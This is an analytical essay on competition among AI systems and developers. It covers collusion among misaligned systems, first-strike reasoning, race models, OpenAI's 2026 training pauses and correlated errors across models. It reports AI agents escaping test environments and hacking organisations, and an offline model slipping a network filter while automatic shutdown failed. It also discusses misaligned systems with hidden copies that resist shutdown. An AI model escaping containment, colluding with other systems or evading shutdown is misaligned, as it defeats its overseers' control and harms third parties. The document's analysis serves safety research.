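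Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right, and that these reasons hold even if no single system is trustworthy. Different systems make different suggestions, independent critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem separately gives more stable results.

A plot among AI systems can be much easier to break when it has more members. Suppose that a group of systems plans to divide the universe equally, that the plan fails if any member betrays it, and that each member thinks each of the others has a 95% chance of keeping its word. With two members, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5% of the universe. With 20 members, each can expect 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 1.9%. People could tempt one of the 20 to expose the plot by offering it slightly more than 1.9% of the universe. Even if all 20 were certain of each other, an offer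 above 5% would be enough.

But this calculation assumes that people can make a credible promise, that the systems value the universe in proportion to their share of it, and that one defector is enough to ruin the plan. If 19 systems can succeed without the twentieth, an informer may be of little use. The calculation also assumes that each system decides independently whether to betray the others. Twenty copies of one model might all reach the same decision for the same reason, and counting them as 20 conspirators would then exaggerate how fragile the plot is.

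Drexler's argument is strongest when one organisation designs the whole arrangement. Competition between developers supplies some diversity, but nobody in a market decides which agents may talk to each other or what they may remember. Companies want agents that can work together for days, keep track of past dealings and find new partners, and those features make collusion easier. Having more developers may therefore do less for safety than having one careful designer who uses models from several of them.

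In an exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that people might be able to keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that those systems could do anything important enough before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks could still help design and test defences that people could put in place before an attacker was ready. So the two disagree partly about how much useful work people can get out of AI while they can still keep systems from cooperating.

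### What each argument assumes about trust

Yudkowsky's argument works only if the systems can verify each other's commitments when people cannot. *A Common-Sense Case* requires less, because governments and criminals often cooperate without proof that the other side will keep its word. Drexler assumes designers can keep the systems uncertain about one another by limiting what they know and how they communicate. Christiano's copying argument doesn't require the aligned groups to verify anything if each can match the unaligned system by itself, but they would need some trust to defend themselves together.

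No current AI system can verify another's commitments in the way Yudkowsky describes. Neither people nor other models can read a model's goals from its weights, and leading developers keep those weights secret. Even a system that had a rival's weights would need proof that the rival was running them. Copies of the same model are in a better position, since each can examine its own reactions to guess what the others will do. Current agents have colluded in experiments, but their collusion did not depend on any such proof.

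Better verification would help the aligned side too. If people had one capable system they could trust, it could inspect commitments and negotiate with the other systems on their behalf. Yudkowsky's 20 systems leave humanity out partly because none of them is working for people. His objection is therefore strongest when alignment has failed everywhere, and weaker when several strong systems are aligned. Misaligned systems might still reach agreements faster than aligned ones, because they don't have to explain each agreement to a person and wait for an answer.

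### Who directs the aligned side

The need to explain and wait is also the main difficulty for the fifth premise. Suppose an aligned system sees a good response to an attack, but its principal does not understand it and refuses permission. If the system defers, it gives an advantage to an opponent that has no principal to consult. If it acts anyway, people no longer direct it. People could also make a bad decision because the opponent has deceived them, and an aligned system that is better at following instructions will carry out the mistake more faithfully.

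Christiano replies that people can delegate the strategy and keep control of the results. An owner might ask a system to earn money and keep it under the owner's control, without approving each investment. The system could then use plans that its owner could not have thought of. But the owner would be relying on the system's judgement about what counts as control, which is one of the things alignment was supposed to guarantee. Delegation therefore makes the balance easier to maintain only if people have already solved much of the alignment problem.

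### Protection against concentrated power

People might prefer several rival developers to have advanced AI, even if a single system would be less likely to turn against them. If one company or government controlled the only advanced system, and that system was obedient, a few people might be able to take over a country without much help. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI could do much of their work. Others could use rival systems to discover a planned takeover and resist it.

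Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties within and across countries. The case for this holds even if leaders mean well, because they can still make mistakes, and mistakes last longer when nobody else has the power to correct them.

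Wide access to AI does not give people control over it, however, because a company that rents its model to everyone can still cut off any customer. Protecting people against the company requires others to have chips and models that it cannot switch off. Location also matters, because one government could take over five developers in the same country. But wider control makes weakest-link harms more likely, so the number of centres of power needed to prevent tyranny could be too many to prevent terrorism. The number of projects also affects how easily governments can oversee them.

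### Why rivals might strike first

A balance can also collapse because each side fears the others. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in 1960 as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Even if neither of two sides wants a war, each may strike because it thinks the other might, and the other, knowing this, has more reason to strike.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the balance is. Let V be the value of continued peace to one system and S the value of striking first, and let being struck be worth nothing. If p is the chance that a rival will strike while this system waits, waiting is worth (1 − p)V. Striking is better when

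S > (1 − p)V.

If peace is worth 100 to a system, striking first is worth 70, and being attacked is worth 0, the system should strike once the chance of being attacked exceeds 30%. One rival with a 10% chance of attacking doesn't reach that threshold. But if there are four rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 34%, which does. In this respect a world of five systems is less stable than a world of two. However, four rivals are harder to defeat at once, which lowers the value of striking first, and any that survive can punish the attacker.

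AI could make such fears worse than they are between states. If an attack on a rival's computers takes minutes, people have no time to check whether a warning is false. A new training run that outsiders can't see may also change a rival's abilities. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader attacks to win before others have built their defences. Fear of a surprise attack can lead to war even between equals, and aligned systems could face the same pressure if waiting put their principals in danger.

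War wastes resources, which gives rivals a reason to bargain, but bargains can fail even when everyone would gain from them, for instance because neither side can prove how strong it is. Drexler argues in *AI Prospects* that uncertainty about how AI and its military uses will develop makes cooperative stability a better route to security than trying to win an arms race.

Stability depends largely on whether a victim can survive an attack and respond. If secure backups and separate data centres reduced the value of a first strike from 70 to 20, the system in the example would strike only if it put the chance of being attacked above 80%. States hid nuclear missiles in submarines for the same reason. But with AI, the precautions that protect a system from its rivals can also protect it from the people who may need to turn it off. A misaligned system with hidden copies in several countries would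 have less reason to strike first and would be much harder to shut down.

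## Whether rivalry makes developers less careful

Developers know that a rival may release first when they decide how long to test a model and how tightly to contain it. If competition leads all of them to cut corners, each new developer makes the existing systems less reliable.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish building their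 AIs.

The temptation to skimp on safety depends on enmity, e, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is better when

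s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of about 0.4. That would give the second team an expected payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win.

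Adding teams shrinks the average lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. The gap is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. When e is 0.5, safety at the average lead falls from about 0.67 to 0.33. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. The two-team figure is higher than the 33% at the average lead because a lead above 0.5 adds no further safety and so can't make up for smaller ones.

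Δ/e is also an upper limit on the leader's safety level. If the second team has already dropped all its precautions and cannot restore them, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ, which at a lead of 1/3 is 0.33 instead of 0.67. The paper assumes for simplicity that all teams have the same enmity. If they differ, a distant but hostile rival can reduce the leader's precautions more than a closer, less hostile one. Suppose the second team is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and the third is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The second team would tolerate a safety level of 0.8 from the leader, but the third would tolerate only 0.3.

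### When more teams do not raise the risk

Teams rarely know each other's capabilities exactly, so Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In the model, µ is the highest capability a team can have, which was 1 in the example above. Skill matters more when µ is larger, because a team can still gain at most one point by abandoning its precautions.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth se to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, the answer is s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. With e at 0.5, the formulas give these chances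 of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When µ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two. Strong teams don't need to skimp on safety, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. The paper says that extra teams always increase the danger when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but by its formula the risk is zero for any number of teams up to ten when µ is 5 and e is 0.5.

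Ignorance is the safest condition in every column, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Developers in 2026 are far from ignorant, since public rankings show within days how far apart their released models are. Their best internal models are less visible, so their situation is probably between the last two rows.

### Second prizes and repeated races

The race in the model ends with one winner, but in the 2026 AI market a company can come second and still earn a lot. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of the year while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion.

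Future systems might still give their owner power over everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would be enough to gain such power. If AI advances through many levels of capability, a developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They argue that staying that far ahead is hard because rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own systems on its outputs.

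In the model, a consolation prize lowers e because losing hurts less. If e drops from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader that is 1/6 ahead can raise its safety level from 0.33 to 0.67. But if nobody wins, the race doesn't end, and developers may be tempted to be less careful at every release. If each of ten releases carries a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 40%. Investors can also put pressure on developers, even if they don't expect a final winner. Liu reports that some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed because its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

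### Safety as a cost or a selling point

Some precautions don't slow a developer down, although in the model all of them do. A contributor to *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, points out that a team needs some degree of safety for its system to work in the real world at all. For example, an agent that deletes its customers' files is unsafe and hard to sell. The training methods that made chatbots follow instructions also began partly as alignment research.

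Other precautions plainly add to a developer's costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches models during training and testing for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that work made up half of a developer's computing, the total bill would rise by 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for the monitoring. Customers would have little reason to pay, since it mostly benefits people outside the company whom an escaped model might harm.

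There is a good argument that rivalry makes developers more careful about faults that customers notice. A hospital with five similar models to choose from can switch if one makes mistakes, which puts pressure on developers that a monopolist wouldn't face. The argument is much weaker for precautions that buyers can't see. Two models may perform equally well for a year even though only one was tested for hidden goals, and the developer that skipped the tests will probably be able to charge less or release sooner.

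Courts and insurers could fill some of this gap by making developers pay for harm to others. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of tests, but doing so raises the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would run the tests. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its expected cost is only $200 million, and skipping the tests is profitable. A policy limit caps an insurer's expected cost in the same way. Liability therefore works better for medium-sized accidents than for the disasters in the model. When there are many developers, a victim may also be unable to prove whose system was responsible.

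Sales figures are weak evidence of whether safety is profitable. Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded developer, and in 2026 it earned more than OpenAI, but its customers may have preferred its models for programming. They also kept buying in a year when Anthropic admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

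### Why racing might defeat itself

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in the racers' own interest, as does *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Both papers are mainly about the United States and China, but their disagreement with the usual view of races also matters for companies.

The usual view is that a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters to the argument.

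| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race. If the first superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would be fatal to the country that built it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to outpace its rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if it stayed under control, it could give a few people power over their own country. They conclude that a country would gain much less by winning the race than by holding back along with its rivals.

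How much trust this takes depends on the payoffs. Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. In the trust dilemma above, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If racing while the other side holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, q would have to be above 50%. With four rivals who decide independently, any one of whom can spoil the agreement, each would have to be about 58% likely to hold back in the first case and 84% in the second. So even if nobody wants a race, a larger group can more easily end up in one because its members doubt each other.

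Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, to reflect the risks of war, misuse and loss of control. With this change alone, racing is still each side's best choice, because 1 is better than the 0 that a side gets by holding back alone. Their conclusion depends more on the claims that winning brings less power than people expect and that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They say they are unsure what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race.

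Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a race can tempt even a worried participant. A country thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. With four such rivals, each independently 20% likely to build one, the chance that at least one does is 59%, and the country would go ahead even if it thought its own project was only slightly more likely than not to be safe. Developers who say that someone else will build dangerous systems anyway use the same reasoning.

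Holding back alone is riskier for a company than for a country in one respect, because a company that falls behind can go bankrupt or lose its staff to a competitor. But a company does not have to fear conquest, and it can ask a government to restrain everybody. The government may refuse if it thinks it is in a race itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that countries competing to be first may relax regulation as well as safety practices.

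Rivalry can also do harm even if no developer skips a test. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next replaces it. They add that much of safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, and that this is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

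### A promise that depends on rivals

Some safety promises explicitly take competition into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires once a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at one of those levels without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

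The clause makes some sense for misuse, because one model's refusal prevents little harm if a competitor's model will help. The same reasoning doesn't apply to misalignment. A rival's badly contained model does not make OpenAI's own model any less likely to escape, and two escaped models are probably worse than one. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment, although the framework elsewhere treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate dangers.

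The conditions would slow a race to the bottom more than they would prevent one. If five developers start with safeguards rated 100 and one drops to 40, the other four could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the first. Each might also judge correctly that its own change adds little to the overall risk, even though the four changes together add a lot. But OpenAI has promised to announce any such adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell when a rival's conduct has led OpenAI to lower its standards. A developer without a written rule could lower its standards without telling anyone.

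OpenAI's written standards have not simply become weaker as competition has increased. The second version of the framework dropped persuasion from the risks it covers but began to track AI self-improvement as a danger in its own right. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, which apply to its competitors too. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.)

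### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work in 2026, while its competitors carried on. In July, a safety test of its models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

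The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November, OpenAI could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

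These pauses count against the strongest version of the race argument, that no developer with close rivals can risk stopping. OpenAI stopped twice and was still second on the Intelligence Index in mid-November. Any competitive harm may come later, since Altman, the company's chief executive, said the August pause would affect more distant releases rather than the next one.

Pauses are weaker evidence that competition does no harm. Before July, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools, and it added the missing protection only after an attack on another company. Haste might explain the gap, but so might a failure to foresee the problem. We also hear about the pauses developers announce, but not about the times they should have paused and didn't. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, which could mean that its safeguards were better or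 that it was less willing to give up its lead.

OpenAI's motives are hard to judge too. Liu quotes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference. The company was also under pressure from a US Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI paused partly to protect its reputation, the pauses support the view that public scrutiny can outweigh the pressure to be first, at least for a few weeks and after a very visible accident.

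Nobody can observe OpenAI in 2026 without Anthropic and Google, so the comparison that would settle whether rivalry makes developers less careful is impossible. A company with no competitors might have tested more patiently, or it might have become complacent because critics could not compare its record with a rival's. Researchers could compare how long a developer tests its models just after a rival's release and in quieter months, but the growing danger of later models would confound the results, since it is a reason to test them for longer regardless of competition.

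### Slowing down together

In July 2026, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (quoted in Vanderpool, 2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day.

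In the race model, every team gains from such an agreement if it holds. The most capable team wins whether all the teams take full precautions or all skimp on them. With a lead of 1/6 and an enmity of 0.5, full precautions raise the value of the race from 0.33 to 1 for the winner and from about 0.17 to 0.5 for each of the others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. The gains are less certain in reality, because a slower pace gives followers time to catch up, and a leader may suspect that they favour the agreement for this reason.

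Competition law is an obstacle to developers agreeing to slow down together. Amodei wrote that companies would need an exemption from antitrust rules to coordinate their pace, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). In it, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A developer that wants to slow down along with its rivals may therefore face less legal risk if it lobbies for a binding rule than if it makes a voluntary pact.

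## Measuring whether different developers' models fail together

How often two models fail together depends on how often each one fails and on how strongly their failures are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the models fail with probabilities p and q, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail with probability

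pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If two models each fail on 10% of tasks, they fail together on 1% of tasks when the correlation between their failures is 0, on 5.5% when it is 0.5 and on 10% when it is 1. They can't fail together more often than the more reliable model fails. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, for example, they fail together on 0.5% of tasks if their failures are independent and on 5% at most. So even if we know exactly how often each model fails, our estimate of how often they fail together could be wrong by a factor of ten.

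### Why agreement is a poor measure

The rate at which two models give the same answer depends mostly on their accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of two-choice questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two independent models that are each 50% accurate agree on half the questions. The first pair agrees more often even though its errors are no more closely related.

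Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image-recognition systems with people, corrects for this. It counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, and then measures how far their agreement exceeds what their accuracy would produce by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose the two 90% accurate models agree on 91% of questions instead of the expected 82%. Then k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions, so when the first one makes a mistake, the second makes one too 55% of the time. Someone who uses the second model to catch the first one's mistakes will catch 45% of them, compared with 90% if the models were independent.

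*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure into CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA has the same form as k but treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose two models get the same half of a four-choice test right and always choose different wrong options on the other half. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, even though comparing their answers would reveal every mistake. Their CAPA score is 0.25, because their observed agreement is 50% and their expected agreement is 33%.

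CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, to account for cases where two models hardly differ but may still choose different answers. For example, one model may give an option 51% and the other 49%.

Whether to count every shared failure or only identical wrong answers depends on the harm. If people compare the models' answers, different mistakes are useful because they reveal that something is wrong. But if five models all miss a flaw in a program, the flaw goes unfound even if each model wrongly flags a different line of code.

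Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. This is a concern for anyone who relies on one developer's model to make up for another's faults, but joint failures can still become rarer as accuracy rises. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, fail together on 7.2% of questions. If their accuracy rises to 95% and the correlation to 0.6, they fail together on 3.1%.

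### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average. Each question there has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

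Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more matching. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Change on HELM | Change on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | Not estimated | +7.6 points |
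| Both more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

On HELM, which includes the best-known commercial models of the time, accuracy mattered about six times as much for shared errors as having the same developer did. A customer who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

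The 33% chance baseline is too low, however, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of the three attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others attract 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Tempting wrong options could therefore explain much of the gap between 33% and 60%. The matching rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which is what matters if one correct system is enough to prevent a harm.

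### Forecasts by three developers' models

Some of the highest correlations come from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026). Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The events had already been decided, so Spiro could calculate each model's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from its forecast. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concluded that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

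Some of the questions dated back to 2019, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. To check, Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with at least 95% confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter misses questions whose answers leaked to only one or two of the models, and it probably removes some that were just easy. Still, leaked answers do not seem to explain the result.

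A more serious problem is that both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen and two people each pick a probability between 0 and 100% at random for every event. Both will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, about what Spiro found for the models. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect.

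Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these are comparable only if researchers calculated people's errors in the same way. All three models overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared direction is better evidence of a shared fault.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting each hard question right. Each is 90% accurate overall. They agree on all the easy questions and 68% of the hard ones, or 84% of the test, so k is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, even though the models share no fault. If only 20% of the questions are hard but each model has a 50% chance of getting each of those right, both are still 90% accurate and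 k rises to 0.44.

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They had hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail on different inputs. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independently written versions fail together more often than independence would predict. Their main insight, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets out formally, was that some inputs are harder than others for any programmer. If θ is the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input, two such programs fail together with probability

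(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the first example above, θ is 0 for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01, so two models fail together on 2% of questions instead of 1%.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tests how much question difficulty could explain the similarity between language models' errors. It applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how likely each model is to answer correctly. Two models count as similar if they fail together more often than predicted. The models' errors were strongly correlated when the analysis left out difficulty, but including it shrank the correlations sharply and made some slightly negative.

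Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty did not explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Both findings could be right, because Jo and colleagues were asking how much similarity there is, not why it increases with accuracy.

However, allowing for difficulty can hide a real shared fault. Suppose every model in a study learned the wrong date for a battle from the same website. They all get the question wrong, so the method classifies it as very hard, and the shared fault doesn't show up in the results. Including a model that had learned the right date from other sources would reveal the fault.

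Jo and colleagues showed that, in practice, similar models can look unrelated when they are compared only with each other. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share data and designs, the models seemed almost unrelated. The similarity became visible as they added models from other developers. They repeated the experiment with 57 simpler models they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these used the same technique, and they too looked unrelated until the researchers added models that used other techniques.

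Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. Someone must therefore decide which similarities to expect before calculating whether models are too similar. The researchers recommend basing that decision on theory, using a varied set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. By this standard, they could not reach a conclusion about HELM, whose models may be independent or may be too alike for the data to reveal a monoculture. They did find some monoculture among the more varied models on Hugging Face. Those models fell into two clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to their strengths.

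### Counting the questions that every model misses

The dispute about difficulty matters for deciding whether shared training is to blame, but joint failures are no rarer or less harmful if hard questions cause them. In the example where 20% of questions are hard and each model gets half of those right, five models with no shared fault would all fail on 0.625% of questions. That is 625 times the 0.001% that their overall accuracy would suggest.

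The remedy depends on why the models fail together. If they learned from the same flawed data, a developer with different data could provide a useful second opinion. If the case is hard for any system, people may need a better model or a human expert. The two explanations can overlap, because a question may be hard only for models trained in a certain way. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe a group of people who are missing from a shared dataset, so that every model trained on it may misjudge them. The group would look like a hard case even though a model trained on a different dataset could judge them correctly.

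When one working system is enough to prevent a harm, the most useful figure is the share of tasks on which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this share directly using up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Questions | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
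| Difficult programming problems | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The last two rows come from the same set of science questions. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to choose the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make joint failure look much rarer than it is. Most of the studies of correlated errors use them. Chen's counts are small, so the true figure for mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 failures might also be mistakes in the answer key, since every model would appear to miss a question whose official answer is wrong.

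Comparing models two at a time cannot replace this count. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three miss the first question, and each also misses a different one of the remaining three. In the second, no model misses the first question, and a different pair misses each of the remaining three. Each model misses two questions in both cases, and each pair fails together once, so every pairwise measure is identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

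Chen found that this matters for real AI models. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that the AI models would all miss the same 2.3% of the mathematics questions, less than half the actual rate. Chen attributes the gap to a group of questions that all the models get wrong, much like the common cause in the earlier example of five systems.

### Newer models

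The leading models of 2026 still make many of the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Having different developers seemed to make little difference. Across a larger set of leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

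Hossain and colleagues also tried to adjust for question difficulty, and the correlation between leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is weaker evidence against Jo and colleagues than it appears, because Hossain's group judged difficulty by how a set of older, weaker models had done, and those models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors. The two groups of models evidently find different questions hard, so the adjustment may have missed most of what makes a question difficult for the leading models.

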